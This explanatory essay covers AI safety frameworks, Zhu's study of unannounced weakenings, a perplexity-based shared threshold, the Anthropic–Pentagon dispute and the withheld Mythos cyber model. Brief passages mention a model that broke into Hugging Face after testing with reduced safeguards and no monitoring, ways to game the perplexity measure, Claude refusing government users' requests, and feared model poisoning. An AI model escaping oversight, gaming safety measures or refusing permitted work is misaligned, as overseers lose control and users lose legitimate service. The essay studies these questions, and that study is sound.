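Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risk below an acceptable level. If the measures were not ready, the company would have to stop, whatever its competitors were doing. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed that unconditional commitment. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) described the rewrite as keeping what had worked and making its decisions more transparent.

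Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. Society cares about the total risk from all developers, and a company that pauses alone controls only its own share. Anthropic argues that if the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

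The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ greatly for a model that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that every developer be able to show that even malicious insiders could not use such a model to cause a catastrophe, which would probably require controls on the developer's own chief executive. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of AI development, alignment tests and published risk reports, but says it cannot guarantee how safe such an advanced model would be.

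Anthropic retained some commitments to delay, but they depend on its competitors and apply only to "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling the speed means making two years of progress in one, so if effective computing power normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold.

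If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can already make such an argument and it cannot yet match them. Neither promise applies if one close competitor has poor safeguards, because Anthropic is then not clearly ahead and its competitors are not all careful. Anthropic says it is worried about this kind of race, but the policy leaves a pause in that case to the company's discretion. Anthropic says it "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

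Whether the change was justified depends largely on how far a pause would set a company back. Constantin reported that OpenAI suspended about two weeks of reinforcement learning in August 2026 and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI remains one of the leading developers, which suggests that a company at the front can pause briefly by itself without losing its position. Nobody has tried a year-long pause, which is closer to what Anthropic's old promise might have required. But outsiders also have less reason to rely on a company's next promise if it withdrew the last one before it became hard to keep.

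### When a competitor takes more risk

In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic took a similar step, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it would have to first confirm that the risk had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium". Experts were divided, and several praised OpenAI for publishing its rules voluntarily.

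The clause is based on marginal risk, the risk that a technology adds beyond what people can already do without it. If anyone can download a model that helps with cyberattacks, withholding a similar one protects nobody from the first. Google reasons the same way about releases. It defines its thresholds by comparison with a world without generative AI, but when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their makers protect them.

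| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on an internal group's advice | An unnamed "governance function" |
| Role of the board | Informed afterwards; must approve if marginal risk is a major reason | A committee oversees decisions | Unspecified corporate bodies review changes to the framework |
| Effect of a competitor with weak safeguards | Can remove the duty to delay a highly capable model | Can lower OpenAI's own requirements | Can make Google's own release look less risky |

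A series of sound decisions about marginal risk can still add up to a bad result. If several companies each release a model only when it raises the total risk by no more than 10%, ten releases could multiply that risk by 1.1^10, or about 2.6. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry in this way.

Anthropic has two partial protections against this. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve a risk report if marginal risk plays a major part in the decision to go ahead, and the company promises to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if other models are just as risky. Readers would then at least know that total risk was rising, though neither measure limits it.

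### Counting the changes that companies do not announce

Readers can check whether a framework has become weaker by comparing the old and new texts line by line, or they can trust the company's summary. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much they would miss by trusting the summary. For twelve developers, Zhu collected every public version of the framework that could be found, along with the company's own account of each revision. Seven developers had published at least two versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

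A change counts as material if it alters what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company will disclose or what follows from a result. Zhu then sorted the material changes by what a reader would learn from the company's account alone. Suppose a company used to test its models every three months and now tests every six. If it writes "we now test half as often", it has announced the change. If it writes "we have updated our testing schedule", the announcement is partial, because a reader learns that the schedule changed but not how. If it does not mention testing, the change is silent.

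Let M be the number of material changes, P the number that the company partially announced and S the number that were silent. The two silent revision rates are:

strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M

A hypothetical company might make 20 material changes, announce 8 clearly, hint at 7 and omit 5. Its strict rate, which counts hints as omissions, is (5 + 7) / 20, or 60%. Its lenient rate, which counts only the changes it left out entirely, is 5 / 20, or 25%. The difference of 35 percentage points is the share of changes the company only hinted at.

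These rates depend on how finely the researcher divides the text. If three of the seven hints concerned a single paragraph on testing, and another researcher counted them as one change, M would fall to 18 and P to 5. The strict rate would drop to 56% and the lenient rate would rise to 28%, with no change in what the company did. When Zhu counted by section instead of by commitment, the real strict rate fell from 64% to 49%, and the lenient rate from 30% to 20%.

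Those real rates come from eight pairs of versions with 392 material changes between them, of which 118 were silent and 134 partially announced. The other four pairs all belong to xAI, which published no account of its revisions and so has no rate. Leaving xAI out makes the industry look more open than it is. Counting its 88 changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient one to 43%.

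By Zhu's count, 75% of the changes to existing commitments across all twelve pairs weakened them, removed them, or moved them to another document. The share falls to about 48% if the 173 new commitments, many of them in Meta's 2026 revision, are also counted as changes. Google's latest revision, by contrast, strengthened ten commitments and weakened six.

Weakenings were also harder to spot. By the strict measure, 70% of them were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The statistical test used here treats every change as independent, although changes in the same revision clearly have a common origin. The pattern's appearance in seven of the eight pairs is more persuasive, because that would happen by chance about 3.5% of the time if weakenings and strengthenings were equally likely to be silent. In some of those pairs, however, the gap was tiny.

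The individual cases are easier to judge than the percentages:

- Google had set one threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The new version refers only to "historical rates", so the number has gone. In its announcement Google DeepMind (2025) said it had "sharpened" its definitions.
- OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models. In the new version this became a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentions it.
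- Anthropic publishes a redline, a copy with every edit marked, for most of its revisions. It did not publish one for version 3.0, its largest revision, which had 86 material changes. It explained at length why it had dropped its unilateral promises, but not that it had also dropped a commitment to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards.

Zhu considers two explanations for these omissions. The first draws on the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the *Challenger* disaster and found that specialists in a large organisation each see only their own part of the work. Changelog writers may therefore leave out changes they did not work on. This would explain why the accounts are patchy, but not why they leave out weakenings more often. The second explanation is that organisations show outsiders their improvements and keep quiet about the rest. Zhu finds that this fits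 the pattern better but does not infer any intention to hide things, since changelog writers may simply be enthusiastic about what they have added.

The study's biggest weakness is that Zhu was the only person who coded the changes. Zhu used Claude models for the first pass and the checks, and settled the disputed cases alone. Anthropic makes Claude, and Anthropic's policies account for 165 of the 392 changes. When two further Claude models coded a sample, their agreement with Zhu on what a company had announced was about 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. Most of the disagreements were about whether an announcement was full or partial, which affects the strict rate. Rechecking also changed the lenient rate, because it moved 84 changes from silent to partially announced. Nobody has measured other industries in the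 same way, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusual.

None of this undermines Zhu's proposal, based on the study, that developers should have to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it became stronger or weaker. California and the EU already require companies to account for a revision, but a general explanation can be enough. A redline alone would help less than such a list, because a company could mark hundreds of edits and leave readers to find the five that matter. The list would take little work, since the company already knows what it changed. Companies could still weaken their frameworks, but critics could object at the time instead of finding out a year later.

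### Who should define "safe"?

De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, studied how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic write about safety. They collected 75 documents from the companies' websites, including policy updates, help pages and opinion pieces, and analysed how the language assigns authority and blame. They found that the companies spread responsibility for safety across themselves, governments, researchers and users, but rarely say who must answer for harm after it happens. The companies also present themselves as the natural authorities on safety. OpenAI, for example, wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal with the effects of advanced AI on society. The companies also describe safety as always evolving and impossible to settle before release, which gives them room for failures.

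This kind of reading shows what a text emphasises, but not why someone wrote it or whether regulators believed it. Some of the statements may also be true. No developer, for instance, can predict everything the public will do with a chatbot. Some of the evidence also points the other way. De and colleagues quote Google saying it would be "undemocratic" to leave certain decisions to companies, and Anthropic writes in its policy that third parties should ideally decide whether a developer's safety arguments are good enough. But the finding about accountability matches the frameworks well, and Google's unnamed "governance function" is a clear example.

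Singhal, who regards the frameworks as security measures, argues that saying a model "went rogue" blames the model alone for the failure, even though people chose its training data, ranked its answers, wrote its principles and set its thresholds. He wants incident reports to record who decided what, as well as what the model did. The Hugging Face break-in shows why this is useful. It can be described as "a model escaped" or as "staff tested a model with reduced safeguards and no monitoring", but the company can learn what to fix only from the second description.

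Singhal also proposes that a developer that keeps its methods closed should have to prove that its model did not cause a reported harm, while one that registers its practices with a public authority would instead face a recognised standard. Even a careful company might be unable to prove that its model did not cause a harm, so the rule would in effect force registration.

Singhal accepts that the frameworks already cover residual harm and assign duties inside the company, and that it is reasonable to start from what a model can do.

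Developers have a serious case for writing the rules themselves, because they know the models best and the tests change quickly. Anthropic once required a full assessment every three months, and found that teams spent their time running tests instead of improving them. It also dropped fixed rules on how much computing power to use in tests, because new research kept making such details obsolete. It published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, faster than any legislature could. Some of the changes made the policy stricter, including one that gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review. Google says that the science is immature and that its own judgements will be partly subjective. OpenAI makes a similar case for public policy, arguing that governments should adopt basic safeguards now and strengthen them with experience.

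This is a good argument for letting developers design the tests and update them often. It is a weaker one for letting them decide how much danger everyone else should accept, because developers can know how a model works without knowing what risk the public is willing to bear. Developers can also stay flexible without hiding their revisions, since a company that can rewrite its policy in a month can also list what it changed. Even experts make mistakes, as OpenAI's own staff did when they misjudged the model that broke into Hugging Face.

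### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

At the end of November 2026, OpenAI proposed that the leading companies share some of these rules. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would move as confidence in safety improved (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). Shared limits would ease the collective action problem Anthropic had cited in February, because a company that stopped at a limit would know its competitors had to stop there too.

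Such a limit needs a measure that works for every company's models. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each step, gives a probability to the token that actually comes next, a token being a word or part of a word. If those probabilities are p1 to pN, then

perplexity = (1 / (p1 × p2 × … × pN))^(1/N)

Suppose a model reads four tokens and gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower score means better prediction. The score takes little compute and can be measured during training. It also falls smoothly as models improve, whereas an ordinary benchmark can no longer distinguish between models once they all get nearly everything right.

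The main weakness of perplexity is that it can miss capabilities a model gains in later training. Models first learn to predict text, which lowers perplexity. Reinforcement learning then teaches them to complete tasks, such as fixing a program or breaking into a server, and can make them much more capable without improving their predictions. A company close to the limit would therefore have a reason to focus on reinforcement learning, the type of training that OpenAI paused in August and for which it wants compulsory safety documentation.

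A company could also game the measure to stay under a limit by training a model to predict ordinary text badly while leaving its other skills alone. Even honest companies could get different scores for equally good predictions. If another model splits the same passage into eight tokens instead of four and gives the whole passage the same probability of 1/256, its perplexity is 2 instead of 4. Companies could fix this by agreeing to measure per character, but that would not solve the other problems.

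OpenAI wants perplexity used alongside other tests, and it wants the first safety check to concern how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* notes that the proposal does not specify the threshold or what a company would have to show to pass it.

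## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on military use

A safety framework sets rules for the developer. Developers also write usage policies, which restrict what customers may do with a model. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, rejected two of Anthropic's usage rules.

The department had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, describes a good working relationship. The department granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. National security users had their own version, Claude Gov, with looser terms than the public's that allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive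 cyber operations. But the terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks a target and attacks it without a human decision.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two.

### Two claims to the same decision

Both sides claimed the right to decide whether Claude may do these things. Anthropic treated this as a question about its product. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department in writing that the limits came from "how these particular models behave", including their failure modes, and that he was not second-guessing how it ran operations. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that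 existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. It is ordinary engineering practice for a manufacturer to state what its product is unfit for. Amodei also offered to help the department move to another supplier, which would let it avoid Anthropic's limits.

The department treated the same question as a military decision. Officials, unlike a software company, answer to voters and courts for how they use force. Someone also has to interpret contract limits by deciding whether a particular mission counts as "autonomous" or a particular search as "mass" surveillance, and a commander cannot wait for a supplier's opinion in the middle of an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that the department call it in real time to ask for exceptions. Joel Thayer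 of the America First Policy Institute filed a brief supporting the department. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a "mission-critical AI vendor" keeping control over lawful military uses.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). If so, Anthropic's limits would have barred little that the department wanted to do. But a spokesman's statement does not bind later officials, and the department objected to Anthropic's power to interpret the limits as much as to the limits themselves.

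Requiring military use to be "lawful" resolves less than the department suggested, because a strike can be lawful even if the software choosing the target is unreliable. Anthropic's argument about surveillance is weaker. If the law has fallen behind the technology, Congress should update it. A contract clause is a poor substitute because it covers only one supplier and can be dropped at the next negotiation.

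### From a contract dispute to a security threat

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would treat the company as a danger to national security by designating it a supply chain risk. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits.

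Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave those that depended on it up to six months to do so. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", even on unrelated work. Hours later OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

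Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March under two procurement laws. Both allow the department to exclude a supplier that might sabotage or manipulate its computer systems. His officials ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. In securitisation theory's terms, he had reclassified a contract dispute as a threat, which made stronger powers available.

The justification was a four-page memo by Michael, who was still negotiating with Anthropic. He wrote that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic answered in court that once the department has installed a model, the company cannot reach it, alter it, shut it down or see what users type into it. The department did not dispute this, but argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a later version. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose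 workings are opaque, which left distrust of Anthropic as its only reason to single the company out. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the contract, two days after calling the company an "unacceptable national security threat".

### "Preventing Woke AI"

In a February post, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". He had already signed an executive order in July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which tells agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The "truth-seeking" principle requires a model to put accuracy first and admit uncertainty. The "ideological neutrality" principle bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgements, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's main example of a forbidden ideology is diversity, equity and inclusion. If a supplier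 breaks these terms and does not fix the problem, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the supplier for removing the model.

A developer might train a model not to judge job applicants by stereotypes about their sex. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights would have counted this as protection against discrimination. An official applying the 2025 order might call it ideological, and the developer would then risk losing the contract and paying for the model's removal. The order did respond to a real fault, since some image generators had changed the race or sex of historical figures. A correction for bias can make a model less accurate, and a government may reasonably refuse to buy the result. However, the word "ideological" is vague enough to cover both inaccurate corrections like these and safeguards against discrimination.

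The order does not prohibit Anthropic's two limits, and it allows exceptions for national security systems. Hegseth linked usage limits to ideology in a January 2026 memo. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he told the department to avoid models with ideological "tuning" and models whose usage policies restrict lawful military applications. In February he described Anthropic's refusal as "corporate virtue-signaling". Walking away from the July 2025 agreement would have cost Anthropic at most $200 million over two years. The company estimated that all the penalties together could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 alone.

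### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because each procurement law has its own route for appeals. Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. She wrote that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026)). On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation before it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a conflict.

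The final rulings also favored opposite sides. Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the department on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose sabotage counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
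| Did Anthropic pose a risk under that law? | No, because open disagreement over a contract is not covert sabotage | Yes, because the department could not be sure Claude would perform as needed |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No, it acted on the refusal of a contract term |
| Did Anthropic have a fair chance to respond? | No, the department should have given notice first | Yes, the department gave prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision |

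The difference in wording explains part of the split, since a stubborn supplier fits "any person" more easily than "an adversary". The rulings on free speech are harder to reconcile, because Hegseth made both designations on the same day over the same dispute. But Lin was also judging Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott, which went well beyond choosing a supplier. The department admitted that no law authorised the boycott.

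The judges also drew different conclusions from similar evidence. The D.C. Circuit majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. It also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. Lin considered such episodes less significant. When Claude refused requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem. In the overseas case, an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use, but Amodei later told the department that the company had no objection.

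The majority's concern is more plausible if it is about reliability rather than sabotage. A model trained to follow a set of values might refuse an order that nobody thought to test. The department tests each new Claude model before using it, but some risk of failure remains even if the model passes, as in the case of the medicines assistant. Any buyer could reasonably refuse that risk, but it is a much weaker reason to stop the buyer's other suppliers from dealing with Anthropic.

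By December 2026 each side had won part of the case. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Lin's final order permanently blocks the measures she reviewed but lets the department stop using Claude. The D.C. Circuit ruling leaves the other designation in force, so the department can bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on them. Other agencies may use Claude, and defence contractors may use it for unrelated business. The government has also been inconsistent in its distrust of Anthropic. Lin cited April news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun using the company's Mythos model.

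On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the exclusion may spread further than the law requires, as lawyers in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advise contractors to assess whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely.

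### What the judges could not decide

The lawsuits allowed judges to examine whether a law gave Hegseth the power he used, whether he followed the steps it required and whether he was punishing criticism. Lin found, for example, that Hegseth had told Congress that less intrusive measures were unavailable but had not discussed any. She also found that the department's rules required its under secretary for intelligence, not Michael, to provide a risk assessment. The litigation also forced the department to defend its claim about remote control of Claude, and the department then abandoned that claim.

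But nobody had to prove that Anthropic's limits made anyone safer. Lin recorded as undisputed that Anthropic held Amodei's views on Claude's reliability, but did not find that those views were correct. To find out, someone would have to measure how often Claude misidentifies targets, how often trained people do, and how many of Claude's errors a human reviewer catches. For surveillance, they would have to measure how much information about Americans Claude collects beyond what its user requested.

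The answer also depends on what replaced Claude. Hegseth said other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. If the department gives the same task to another company's model, Anthropic's refusal doesn't prevent harm from that use, and it could cause more harm if the other model is less reliable. OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater". Neither lawsuit required a judge to examine whether the safety layer worked.

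One exchange at the D.C. Circuit hearing in May came close to the safety question. Judge Gregory Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). They offered these concerns as a reason to let the department exclude Claude, but the same concerns are an equally good reason to keep a person in control of any weapon that uses Claude, as Anthropic's terms required.

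Anthropic could afford to sue, and former military leaders and employees of rival companies filed briefs supporting it. The soldiers and civilians whom an unreliable system might kill had the most at stake, but they had no comparable way to challenge the department's choice of software.

### Khlaaf and West on borrowed safety terms

Neither Anthropic nor the department said how reliable an autonomous weapon would have to be. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies have helped create this gap. They start with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who developed early methods of risk analysis. Starr proposed that the risk from nuclear power should never exceed about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. He thought experts should estimate a risk and society should decide how much of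 it to tolerate.

Engineers turn such a decision into a target failure rate for each protective system. On one common scale, a system at the lowest level may fail in 1% to 10% of the cases where it is needed, and one at the highest level in 0.001% to 0.01%. Khlaaf and West complain that AI companies promise that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining that term or giving a number.

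Khlaaf and West call the companies' approach "safety revisionism", meaning that companies keep engineers' terms but change their meaning. A safety case used to show that a system met a threshold set beforehand, but Google DeepMind's framework used safety cases to help set the target. Red-teaming used to mean staging an attack to see whether an organisation could detect it and respond. In AI it usually means trying to make a model produce harmful text. A military buyer who hears these terms may think a system has passed checks that nobody has done. Khlaaf and West add that companies defend the looser standards by pointing to an arms race with China, and cite an article Amodei co-wrote as an example.

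Khlaaf and West's main American case is Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that assessed language models by their general capabilities rather than for particular missions. It ended with the creation of a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". They contrast this general assessment with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements. They also warn that mistakes in the early stages of an attack, such as a bad translation of an intercepted call, carry through to the choice of target.

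The 2026 dispute does not fit this argument well. Anthropic reasoned as a safety engineer would when it said Claude was not reliable enough for a specific lethal use, and the Pentagon, its customer, demanded that it lift the restriction on that use. The Pentagon also tests Claude with prompts that imitate real military tasks and compares the results with human answers, so it does not rely only on AI companies' general benchmarks.

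Khlaaf and West could reply that Amodei never gave an error rate and that the department has not published a pass mark. Anthropic was also deciding for itself how much risk was tolerable, a role Starr wanted to keep from experts. And its limits left Claude available for intelligence analysis, where a mistake can also lead to the wrong target being chosen. These points defend their argument about thresholds well. They support less well the claim that the companies' vocabulary made military adoption easier, because Khlaaf and West do not identify an official who approved a system after misunderstanding a term. Hegseth wanted the companies' restrictions removed, so he did not need their safety language.

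Their refusal to use human performance as a benchmark is harder to defend. They reject it because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. But the people who already identify targets also make mistakes, and a threshold that ignored this could rule out a system that would kill fewer civilians than the analysts it replaced. The comparison is still relevant, though unpredictable failures are a reason to test for rare, severe errors as well as average accuracy.

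Khlaaf and West want legislatures, courts and civil society to agree on tolerable levels of risk for particular uses. For autonomous weapons, that level might be a maximum rate of mistaken attacks, measured under realistic conditions. With such a standard in place, the department could have tried to show that Claude met it, and Anthropic would have needed evidence that Claude did not.

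## Models and findings withheld on safety grounds

The judges in the Pentagon case could at least read the contract terms and the emails. Outsiders can check much less when a company withholds a model or a discovery that it says would be dangerous to release, because they would need access to the model or discovery to test that claim.

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any piece of text, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It published a small version first and then larger ones in stages. In August two recent graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, built their own copy of the full model with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the original in November and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

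That result alone could not show whether the delay was necessary, because there would also be no misuse to find if the delay had prevented it. But no large-scale misuse came to light after the full release, which suggests that OpenAI had overestimated the danger. The GPT-2 case is a fair reason to ask for evidence when a company withholds a model, though it is weak evidence about models seven years newer and far more capable.

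### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than "all but the most skilled humans" and had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon, and did not expect all of them to be careful. It wanted defenders to repair the most important software first.

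Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners in Project Glasswing, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations. Two of the launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so their excluded rivals had a commercial as well as a defensive reason to want access.

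Anthropic published benchmark scores, a long report on the model's abilities, and descriptions of a few software flaws that maintainers had already repaired. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. For many of the unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text has not changed since April. A matching code does not show how serious the flaw was or how much help the model had in finding it.

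Britain's AI Security Institute also tested the model and reported, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks, in a field where models were already improving quickly. Outside opinion was divided. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) thought the restriction sounded necessary, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a sceptic who thought the model "smells overhyped" and complained that outsiders could not evaluate it. The sceptic also asked under what conditions the model had found the flaws and how much people had helped.

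### Epoch AI checks the public evidence

Two months later, Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, gathered the public evidence. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates two skills that Anthropic's announcement had combined. An attacker must find a flaw in the code and also exploit it, which means working out how to use the flaw to make the software do something it should not.

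For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into an index and fitted a straight line to the trend since early 2025. A model's height above the line can be converted into time. If the line rose by two points a month, for example, a model 14 points above it would be seven months ahead. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. There is little doubt that Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend, but the size of its lead is quite uncertain.

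The review also explains why some people had seen no difference between the two models. Some testers had used an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and several of the older benchmarks were too easy to separate the models. On one of the British institute's simulated attacks, the April version completed the whole sequence in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model completed it. Restricted access generally carries the risk that outsiders will judge a model by an earlier version, because the developer decides which version they can test.

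Epoch AI found no benchmark hard enough to compare the best models at finding flaws, so it counted publicly recorded flaws at 21 organisations. The number rated high or critical was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also paid for a lot of extra searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

Test results from curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, support this suspicion. Its maintainers had reportedly already scanned the code with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was more impressed with the model and judged it as capable as elite security researchers. Epoch AI thinks earlier models were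 already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. That still saves defenders a lot of work. To settle the question, someone would have to give Mythos Preview and an older model the same code and budget.

Epoch AI nevertheless rejected the idea that the model's abilities were just hype. It expected a wide release to force software makers to fix flaws much faster or suffer many more successful attacks.

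### The marginal-risk test

An impressive jump in ability does not by itself justify a restriction. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a way of working out marginal risk, the idea behind OpenAI's clause on riskier competitors. They wrote it for models that anyone can download, and found that most of the published studies of misuse they examined had left out some of the steps. The same six steps work for Mythos Preview as it stood in spring 2026:

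1. **Name the threat.** The analyst states who would attack whom, and how. Here, criminals or hostile states would use the model to turn flaws in common software into working attacks.
2. **Estimate the risk without the model.** Attackers already had skilled people and other AI. Anthropic put the cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes sophisticated hacking abilities in models throughout 2025 and another notable jump in February 2026, although the institute still wanted policymakers to treat Mythos as an urgent national security risk.
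3. **Look at existing defences.** Large software makers scan their code and send out repairs. Many hospitals, schools and small firms install those repairs late.
4. **Find evidence of the added risk.** Epoch AI's review gives good evidence for exploitation and unclear evidence for finding flaws.
5. **Ask how easily defenders could deal with the addition.** They can use the same model to find and repair flaws first, so a few months' head start is worth a lot to them.
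6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The lead might be 3 months or 13. The case for restriction also assumes that attackers could not get a similar ability elsewhere or steal the model from one of the partners.

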